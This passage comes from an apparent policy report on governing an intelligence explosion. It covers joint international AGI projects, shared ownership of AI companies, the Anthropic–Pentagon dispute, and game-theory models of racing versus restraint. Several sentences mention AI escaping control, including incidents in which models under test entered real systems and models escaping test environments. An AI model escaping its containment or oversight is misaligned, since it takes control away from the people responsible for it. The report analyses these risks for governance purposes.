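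Non-members that obeyed the same limit would be "in good standing". They could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The first agreement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was, and members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

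### One decision under the voting rule

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include choosing the companies that do the work, setting limits on the values the AI follows, deploying a model, releasing its weights, deciding which countries are in good standing, and changing the treaty.

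Suppose the project has finished a powerful model and the United States wants to sell access to it. Deployment is a major decision, so the United States needs the support of six of the nine founders, including itself, and 66.7% of the votes. MacAskill does not specify how the other eight founders would divide their 15%, but equal shares would give each just under 1.9%. If Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan agree, the United States has its six founders but only 61.4% of the votes. Adding Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea would bring the total to 67%. Otherwise, the United States would need the support of countries that had invested later.

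The United States could block any major decision, because the other members together would hold only 48% of the vote. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, however many votes the United States gathered. This is a stronger check on the United States than Intelsat had, where it usually needed only a few votes beyond its own.

The check would not cover every decision that matters in a takeoff. The size and timing of training runs are not among the major decisions, although adopting the project's general policy on scaling up safely would require two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill also does not say whether "deploying" a model includes using it inside the project to speed up AI research. If internal use does not count, the United States could start an intelligence explosion with its own 52% of the votes.

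The United States' voting power also depends on which shares carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and neither their shares nor the 10% for countries in good standing carried votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 67 points, or about 78%. It would then have more than two-thirds of the votes without any ally, and only the separate requirement for six founders would restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement, perhaps by oversight, so allied negotiators would need to restore it.

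### Divided custody of chips and weights

Voting rules would be of little use if the United States could take the finished AGI and ignore its partners. MacAskill therefore proposes physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine countries agreed.

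Shamir's secret sharing, a method mathematicians have known for decades, could require six founders to cooperate before anyone could decrypt the model's weights. The project would hide the key in a polynomial of degree five and give each founder one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. This protects weights in storage, but the project would normally have to decrypt a model to run it. An American government that seized a working data centre might then get the weights without the founders' shares of the key.

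Oppenheimer's group relied on a similar division of plants between countries. A country that seized a plant would have needed a year or more to build an arsenal, whereas a country that seized a data centre running AGI could use it immediately. Since half of the chips would be in the United States, it could seize as much computing power as all the other founders had together.

The shutdown switches are supposed to prevent this, but MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse them. In a milder version, each founder would own part of the project's chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States broke the agreement, it could lose its allies' chips but would keep its own, which would be the largest share.

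### Compared with the alternatives

MacAskill compares his plan with three others. The first is a project run by the US government alone. He thinks an international project would be less likely to end in dictatorship, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. It could also pool several countries' money, talent and chip supplies to gain a longer lead over competitors.

An American project could adopt some safeguards too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to stop training runs, emergency procedures for pausing, and protected ways for staff to object. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise development. These safeguards would help officials notice danger, but the board's authority would come from Congress, so foreign governments would have no say if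 American institutions failed.

The choice between a single project and regulated private companies is more evenly balanced. A single project would reduce racing and might guard its models better, but it would put more power in one place and could slow innovation. Bostrom has explored an alternative that keeps private companies and spreads their ownership around the world. MacAskill's main hesitations about his own plan all concern how it compares with regulated private companies.

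A project run by the United Nations would have more legitimacy than a coalition of democracies and would be more likely to include China. But a veto in the Security Council could paralyse it, as the threat of one stalled the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. MacAskill also expects a UN project to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and he considers it much less feasible.

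Governments could commit to a single project in stages. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies start with a pilot, invest more if it goes well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. An international inspection agency and controls on chip exports would support the project. This plan is easier to begin than MacAskill's, but Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. If takeoff begins within two years, the allies might still be running the pilot.

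MacAskill thinks the United States might join because it would share the costs and secure its supply of chips while keeping control of most decisions. Allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment or to start their own project, as Europeans did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today and would become plausible mainly if governments came to expect an intelligence explosion.

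### Bureaucracy, leaks and an excluded China

A project run by nine governments could be slow and badly managed, so it might fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let a misaligned AI escape control. To avoid this, MacAskill proposes giving the other countries influence over only a few decisions and letting the US government handle the rest. This would make the project faster, but also more like the American project it is meant to improve on.

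More members would also mean more opportunities for spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, came with the British team. A participant in the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests limiting membership, requiring strong security from contractors, and sharing encrypted pieces of the weights rather than all the technical information. Intelsat shared its technical information freely, so an AI version would have to give up one of the benefits that attracted members to the original. The participant adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to build and publish their own frontier AI, which would prevent some leaks.

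China's exclusion from the founding group is the more serious problem. Even if China bought every share on offer, it would have less than a quarter of the votes and could not block a major decision by itself. It would have to stop training its largest models while an American-led project trained even larger ones. The promise to respect its sovereignty would come from countries that might soon be strong enough to break that promise. Chinese leaders could reasonably see the project much as Stalin's advisers saw the Baruch Plan, and decide to race against it or sabotage it.

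Under the plan, China would get profits, access to some models and a chance to invest, which is more than it would get if the United States won the race. It might accept this if it expected to lose. But the offer would appeal least if China thought it could still win, which is also when it would be most able to threaten the project. MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and either would reduce the time for caution that the project's monopoly was supposed to provide.

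Including every major power would create other difficulties. Finke points out that a successful global project could become more powerful than any of its member states, which gives each government a reason not to create it. If a halt could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but worries about its novelty, the quality of its decisions and the power it would concentrate. He has become less confident since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that a software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. He published these doubts in January 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic have since made rapid acceleration look more likely, and the incidents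 in which models under test entered real systems suggest that commercial incentives have not solved alignment yet.

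## Separate civilian development under shared ownership and common rules

The main alternative to a joint project is closer to what exists now. Private companies would go on building AI, foreigners would own part of them, and governments would agree on rules for all of them. Nobody has drafted this as a single plan, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the ownership part, and others have proposed ways to write the rules, enforce them and share safety research.

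### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under five conditions. People and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host country, probably the United States, would make it harder for itself to seize the company. The company would strengthen its own governance, for example with a board that met more often and had staff to investigate problems. The host government would set rules for responsible development or partner with the company. Finally, countries would add any international agreements they wanted and could reach.

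Bostrom describes this as roughly an improved version of the status quo. Anyone can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the main chip suppliers. Anthropic was still private when he wrote, but it listed its shares in November 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that an Abu Dhabi investment company was among those that gained most. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund had also invested, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

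Bostrom's model has two versions. In the first, governments help one company get far ahead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' chips and letting it buy those competitors. Its lead would then give it time to pause for safety work. In the second, several companies compete, as they do now. Bostrom does not choose between them, although the choice matters a great deal for loss of control, because having foreign shareholders does not stop companies from racing each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

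Bostrom thinks his model suits short timelines because it uses existing company law and stock markets, private investors supply the money, and today's developers would prefer it to nationalisation. An "Intelsat for AGI" would first need a treaty and a great deal of public money. He also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a fast takeoff, so he would have officials meet the company's leaders regularly, or place government representatives inside it. That would speed up oversight, but it would also make it easier for the government to take over the company, and Bostrom accepts that shareholders might then need extra protection.

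### What a foreign stake would buy

A country that loses a race to superintelligence may get nothing, but if it owns part of the winner, it gets some of the profits and votes. Its richest and most powerful citizens may also have their own money invested, which they could lose if their government sabotages the project. Bostrom hopes shared ownership would make rivals less desperate.

Suppose, for example, that Chinese leaders think they have a 30% chance of winning a race, and Chinese investors own 20% of the leading American company, the kind of limit Bostrom suggests for any one country. If the winner's total gains are worth 100, China gets 20 by holding back, compared with nothing if it had no stake. If it races, it has a 30% chance of getting 100 and a 70% chance of getting 20, an average of 44. If there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe that destroys everyone's gains even when China holds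 back, racing becomes the worse choice only if it raises that risk above about 57%.

The figure would fall to 37% if Washington cancelled the shares of any country that raced, but the model is supposed to rule out such seizures. It would fall much further if the gains were so large that a fifth of them was nearly as good as all of them. If Chinese leaders valued their fifth at 90 instead of 20, and kept it even if they raced, racing would be the worse choice once the risk passed about 8%. A stake therefore gives a government a strong reason not to race if it mainly wants wealth, but only a weak one if it mainly wants to be stronger than its rival.

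Bostrom concedes much of this. The United States might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, so a rival with a large stake could still build its own AGI for security, even if it trusted the United States to respect that stake. He claims only that foreign shares would reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects at the margin, and might do more if everyone saw racing as extremely dangerous.

Investors might get a smaller share of the votes than of the profits. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of share, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes. Suppose a company had 900 million shares of the first class, 99 million of the second and one million of the third. A fund that bought 200 million first-class shares would receive 20% of the profits but only 7% of the votes. The million shares in the third class, 0.1% of the total, would carry 35% of the votes. Bostrom suggests reserving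 the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, which would give China a reason to accept them. Existing companies give outside investors less control. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's founders will largely control it indefinitely through a special share, so Abu Dhabi and Qatar have bought a share of its earnings but very little say over its AI.

Readers on LessWrong objected to the rewards for founders and early investors. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of adding to the danger, and was unhappy that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for people who did not share that concern. Bostrom answered that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates did not approach confiscation.

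### Whether a government would leave the company alone

The arrangement depends on the host government not interfering. Bostrom argues that American property law is a safer guarantee than an American treaty. In 1944 the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. A later act of Congress can override any treaty, while the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, even from foreign owners.

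That protection is weakest for Chinese investors, who matter most here. Bostrom notes that emergency laws have let the US government freeze or seize foreign assets during security crises. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, and Chinese officials would expect the same treatment in a war over Taiwan.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test. American defence agencies were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon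 held that no supplier should have a veto over its operations.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. No American company had received the supply-chain risk designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

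Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

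In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

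Part of this supports Bostrom. Nobody confiscated any shares, a court struck down some of the government's actions, and investors still wanted the stock eight months later, although Anthropic had to list the conflict among its risks, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports. But the law protected ownership much better than control. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, every shareholder would have kept the same stake, but the company would have lost its say over what the armed forces did with Claude. A Chinese fund with 20% of the company would then have part-owned a system that the American military could use as a weapon.

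The courts were also slow by the standards of a takeoff. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won its first final judgment five and a half months later. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, that would allow about four and a half years' worth of progress. The Pentagon also had other suppliers in 2026, but a government that believed one company held a decisive strategic advantage would try much harder to get its way.

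Bostrom suggests physical safeguards as well as legal ones. The company could place data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize them all. Its American data centres could also be built to run only while they kept receiving signed messages from enough foreign governments. If at least four of nine governments had to send messages, any six could shut the company down by staying silent. These ideas resemble MacAskill's switches for an international project, and Washington might refuse them for the same reasons. Open Global Investment could start tomorrow without these safeguards, but it would then do little to reassure China. Adding them might reassure China, but they would take time to negotiate and build, and the plan would lose much of its advantage in speed.

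### A convention at the start of takeoff

Shared ownership also leaves open what the common rules should be. William MacAskill suggests that governments settle many of them at the last sensible moment. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a January 2026 Forethought note, he proposes that the United States promise to pause frontier development for one month once AI crosses an agreed threshold. Delegates would spend the month drafting treaties.

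A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that AI is still unlikely to escape control and other countries can still put pressure on the leader, for example by withholding essential equipment. He wants it late enough that politicians can see what is coming and negotiators can use AI to help them think.

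Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and did not steal AI models or commit other hostile acts. The most important participants would be the United States, China and some European countries. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter. The treaties would cover further AI development, spending on safety, who may have superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and claims to space resources. They would also address what rights digital minds should have, and how to protect democracy and people's incomes once machines can do all work, including that of soldiers and police.

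MacAskill's case is partly political. Because AI progress is gradual, a formal starting point would give governments and campaigners a date to prepare for. A one-month pause would not erase the United States' lead if it was several months ahead, and the convention could extend the pause. He also imagines AI researchers forming a union and refusing to work past the threshold unless the US government kept its promise.

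He admits that the plan works only if takeoff lasts months or a few years. If it took weeks, the important decisions might be made before delegates arrived, while over decades ordinary political processes could be enough. The United States might also ignore the treaties soon afterwards, once it was strong enough. MacAskill replies that it might choose to keep them anyway, or agree to continue development only through an international project.

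It would be hard to judge when the threshold had been reached. Even with inside access, METR could only guess how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, and an expert panel would need the same kind of access to several companies, including Chinese ones. A commenter on the note worried about a false alarm, and that governments waiting for an explosion that never comes would neglect dangers that build up gradually.

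A month is also too short to check who has paused. MIRI's treaty allows 120 days just to find and register large clusters of chips. Governments would have to build the inspection system before the threshold, and write most of the treaties too. MacAskill expects this, since people drafting a new constitution usually do much of the work before their convention meets. The convention could speed up a final bargain between governments that had prepared for it, but it could not replace the preparation. MacAskill has no current plans to take the idea further.

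### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes enforcing common rules through trade. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries after checking that their regulators enforced them. National authorities would inspect companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips. A member that failed to apply these trade rules could lose its own certificate, which would give it a reason to enforce them.

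Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States bars airlines from opening new routes to American airports if their home regulator falls short of ICAO standards. If a country let its companies release powerful AI models without safety tests, its regulator would lose certification, its developers would have trouble buying chips, and its exporters would lose customers until the government fixed the problem. Companies with no interest in AI safety would then lobby for better regulation.

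This proposal suits separate development because each country keeps its own companies and inspectors, and no foreign official needs to see a model's weights. It is much weaker against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, because refusing their AI-related goods would be extremely expensive for everyone else, particularly once most goods involved AI in their production. The proposal also doesn't cover military AI, so a government could obey every rule while running a secret military project.

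Governments have not created the organisation. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses evidence and does not certify anyone. Trade restrictions have gone further than certification. The United States already restricts chip sales, but mainly to hold back particular countries, and a buyer cannot earn access by regulating AI well. MacAskill's joint project and MIRI's halt would both deny chips or trade to countries that broke their rules. If China could regain access to chips by meeting a published safety standard, export controls would reward caution as well as slow a competitor, but the United States would have to be willing to sell the chips.

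### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could work together on safety without agreeing on any of this. The usual worry is that safety research also makes AI more useful. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research, then helped turn language models into popular products.

Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess the risks of cooperating on each kind of research. Joint work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols is among the most suitable for cooperation.

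Verification research might produce a device that shows whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. Both countries would have to trust the device, so both have reason to help design it, and it would not make anyone's AI more capable. Shared protocols might set out how developers should respond when a model escapes its test environment, or how one government should warn another. Joint testing of models is riskier, because a good test for biological weapons skills contains information about how to make such weapons, and the results reveal to a rival what a model can do. Countries could share general testing methods and keep the most sensitive questions and scores to themselves.

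The most valuable alignment research may be the hardest to share. A technique that makes AI reliably follow instructions would lower the risk of losing control in both countries, but it would also make each side's military AI more dependable. A US government that thinks a Chinese superintelligence might escape and kill Americans should want Chinese developers to have the best safety methods available, but one that mainly fears an obedient Chinese superintelligence would hesitate to share them.

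Researchers from the US and China agreed on a list of safety research priorities at a meeting in Singapore in 2025, and the US-China dialogue of 2026 could give this research official support. Verification research should come first, because every agreement described so far needs verification tools that do not exist yet.

### Technologies that favour defenders

Governments can also try to make an AI lead less dangerous by developing defences faster than weapons. Bostrom has long called the general idea differential technological development. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a version called "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defence.

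Some of the best candidates are physical, such as clean indoor air, stockpiles of good masks and spare vaccine factories. These would work against a new virus, and governments could start on them now. In computing, AI can find and fix security holes before attackers use them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains why more investment on both sides could help attackers at first and defenders later. The first automated searches find many unrepaired holes, but few are left to exploit once defenders have searched just as thoroughly and fixed what they found. Giving defenders early access to powerful models would shorten the dangerous period.

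Developers can also choose which abilities to develop in AI. MacAskill's joint project, for example, would limit AI's ability to do AI research. In Forethought's series on international projects, he writes that promoting helpful abilities at the same time could weaken the incentive to race and make companies more willing to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements.

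Defences can still make a rivalry worse. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because a country that could stop its rival's missiles might feel free to strike first. The interceptors that Aschenbrenner expects from robot factories would revive that fear. Secure software would also make MAIM more dangerous by ruling out covert sabotage. Vaccines and clean air threaten nobody's deterrent, so a government can pay for them without an agreement and share them with its rivals. They would save many lives in an accident or attack, but would offer little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped control, because it could look for a weakness nobody had thought to defend.

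## Do rival states gain more from restraint than from racing?

Aschenbrenner objects to an early treaty because he thinks each side would gain too much by cheating. Katzke and Futerman think each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. These are two different situations, and each has a name in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

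In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would break a promise of restraint even if it were certain that its rival would keep one. Yet when both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone.

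In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would need penalties or countermeasures strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. In an assurance game, it would mainly need to show each side that the other is complying.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, an even outcome is worth 50, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If both countries hold back, there is still a 5% risk of catastrophe. If either races, the risk is p. The table shows the expected value for one country.

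| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 47.5 | 0 |
| Country races | 100(1 − p) | 50(1 − p) |

If p is 30%, racing is worth 70 against a rival that holds back and 35 against one that races. Racing beats holding back in both cases, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 35 each, though mutual restraint would have given them 47.5 each. If p is 70%, racing alone is worth only 30, so a country that expects restraint should hold back too. Holding back becomes the better response to restraint when p rises above 52.5%. If p is below 5%, both countries would do better in a race than under mutual restraint, so neither would want an agreement.

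When the risk is above 52.5%, restraint by both is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country could gain by changing its own choice alone. But racing by both is also an equilibrium, so restraint still depends on trust. At a risk of 70%, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. At a risk of 60%, that likelihood would need to be at least 73%.

In this example, racing by both countries is always an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gets a different result by analysing a game in which only the racer is in danger. Unsafe development by both players is the only equilibrium in that game when the risk is below about 51.5%, and safe development by both is the only one above about 92%. Losing control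 of a superintelligence would hurt everyone, so governments cannot count on high risk to rule out a race as it does in that game.

### What moves the threshold

The discouragingly high threshold of 52.5% assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing. If a catastrophe counts as −100 instead of 0, restraint becomes an equilibrium at a risk of about 29%. At −900, the threshold is just under 10%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point with a simpler model in which nothing bad happens if nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. In the worked example the threshold can never fall below 5%, because restraint itself carries a 5% risk and a government should be deterred only by the risk that racing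 adds.

The threshold also depends on how much a leader values winning. Suppose a leader thinks superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage, so that winning is worth 55 and losing 45. If a catastrophe is still worth 0, the threshold drops from 52.5% to about 14%. A bigger prize raises it. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that some leaders might see superintelligence as their personal chance to escape ageing and death, which would make winning worth a great deal to them.

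Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not the dominant choice. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They first lower mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of a race, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone, partly because it might lose control of its own AI. A slightly larger prize for racing alone would restore the dilemma, while slightly more danger to a country racing alone would make restraint the better choice if its rival was also restrained.

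In the worked example and the LessWrong post, a higher cost of losing does not change the point at which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, because nobody loses when both countries hold back, but it does increase how much trust they need. If losing is worth −50 and everything else stays the same, a country facing a 70% risk must be 63% sure of its rival's restraint, up from 46%. But if somebody will eventually win even when both are careful, each country could still come second under an agreement, and fear of that makes cheating more tempting. A halt like MIRI's would remove that fear for as long as it lasted, while a slowdown would do so only if it kept the two countries level, as Plan A tries to do.

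### Two equal countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume that one of two identical countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline against a faster rival has a smaller chance, x. If either speeds up, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

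(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game when c is larger. The left side is what a country expects to gain by speeding up alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, that gain is 24, so any shared cost below 24 leaves both countries racing.

In this model, c is the same whether one country races or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by joining in, and its best response is always to race too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the risk, which would weaken the case for matching a rival.

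They also consider countries that choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives, where each can threaten to race permanently if the other ever speeds up. With the same numbers, a shared cost of 10, and no profits from AI along the way, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, because 24 is more than 10. With repeated choices, the threat keeps both countries at the baseline as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. In practice, a round is roughly the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. The threat, strong while AGI is many rounds away, becomes weak once a cheater could reach AGI before anyone reacts, so fast detection matters more as takeoff approaches.

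*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

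### A leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and allows for one being more advanced, as is the case with the United States and China. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but its chances are lower if its rival races. The harm from losing control, C, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so C = 2 means losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

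If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). Q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a little extra speed makes a big difference to who wins.

For evenly matched, hostile states (W = 1, σ = 0.1), the first threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, because it would still be in contention and so keep some chance of a safe outcome. Either doubling σ or reducing W to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8. One way to reduce W would be to sell China a share in the leading American company, as Bostrom suggests.

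When one state is ahead, it can choose to pause while the other races, a result that neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the assurance game allows. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and C is 2. The leader would then pause whatever its rival did, but the laggard would race, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Both would pause only if C were at least about 3.6. On these assumptions, the laggard is harder to persuade. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe, reaches a more hopeful result for rivals that are only moderately hostile, in which the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

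Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Their formula supports that conclusion but does not show that governments are already past the threshold. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The assumption that pausing is perfectly safe also favours restraint, since any risk during a pause would raise the thresholds.

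### More competitors

The earliest of these models, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), examines how much safety competing teams would give up if one of them were certain to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its level of care. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

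The table applies the formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by half that range.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

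More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

Extra competitors also make restraint harder to sustain. In the worked example, two countries that hold back share a prize of 100. If three countries share it equally, each expects about 32 from restraint, while racing alone is still worth 100(1 − p). The threshold rises from 52.5% to about 68% with three countries and 81% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

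This favours proposals that reduce the number of independent developers, such as a single international project. It also makes a US–China agreement harder to keep if either government cannot control its own companies, because those companies then act as additional players.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

The table suggests that ignorance is safer, which counts against inspections and published research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more qualified conclusion by dropping the assumption that the best performer always wins. Its two states also trade safety for performance, but the outcome depends partly on luck. Luck matters less when "decisiveness", the amount by which a small lead improves a state's chances of winning, is higher.

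When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut back sharply on safety. This second effect is stronger when small leads are decisive. In one set of calculations for hostile rivals, secrecy was more dangerous when decisiveness was below 6, and public knowledge was more dangerous above that level. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead worth a tenth of a full safety effort gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

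They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". American officials privately believed they were far behind and rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy drove that race, whereas the launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Both events date from October 1957 and involve the same two countries, so they are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals, is a more independent case.

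Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge most dangerous when small leads are more decisive, as they would be in a fast takeoff. But in their model each state chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot use what it learns to respond to cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate risks, either racing or keeping pace with safety research can be an equilibrium, and at high risks only keeping pace is.

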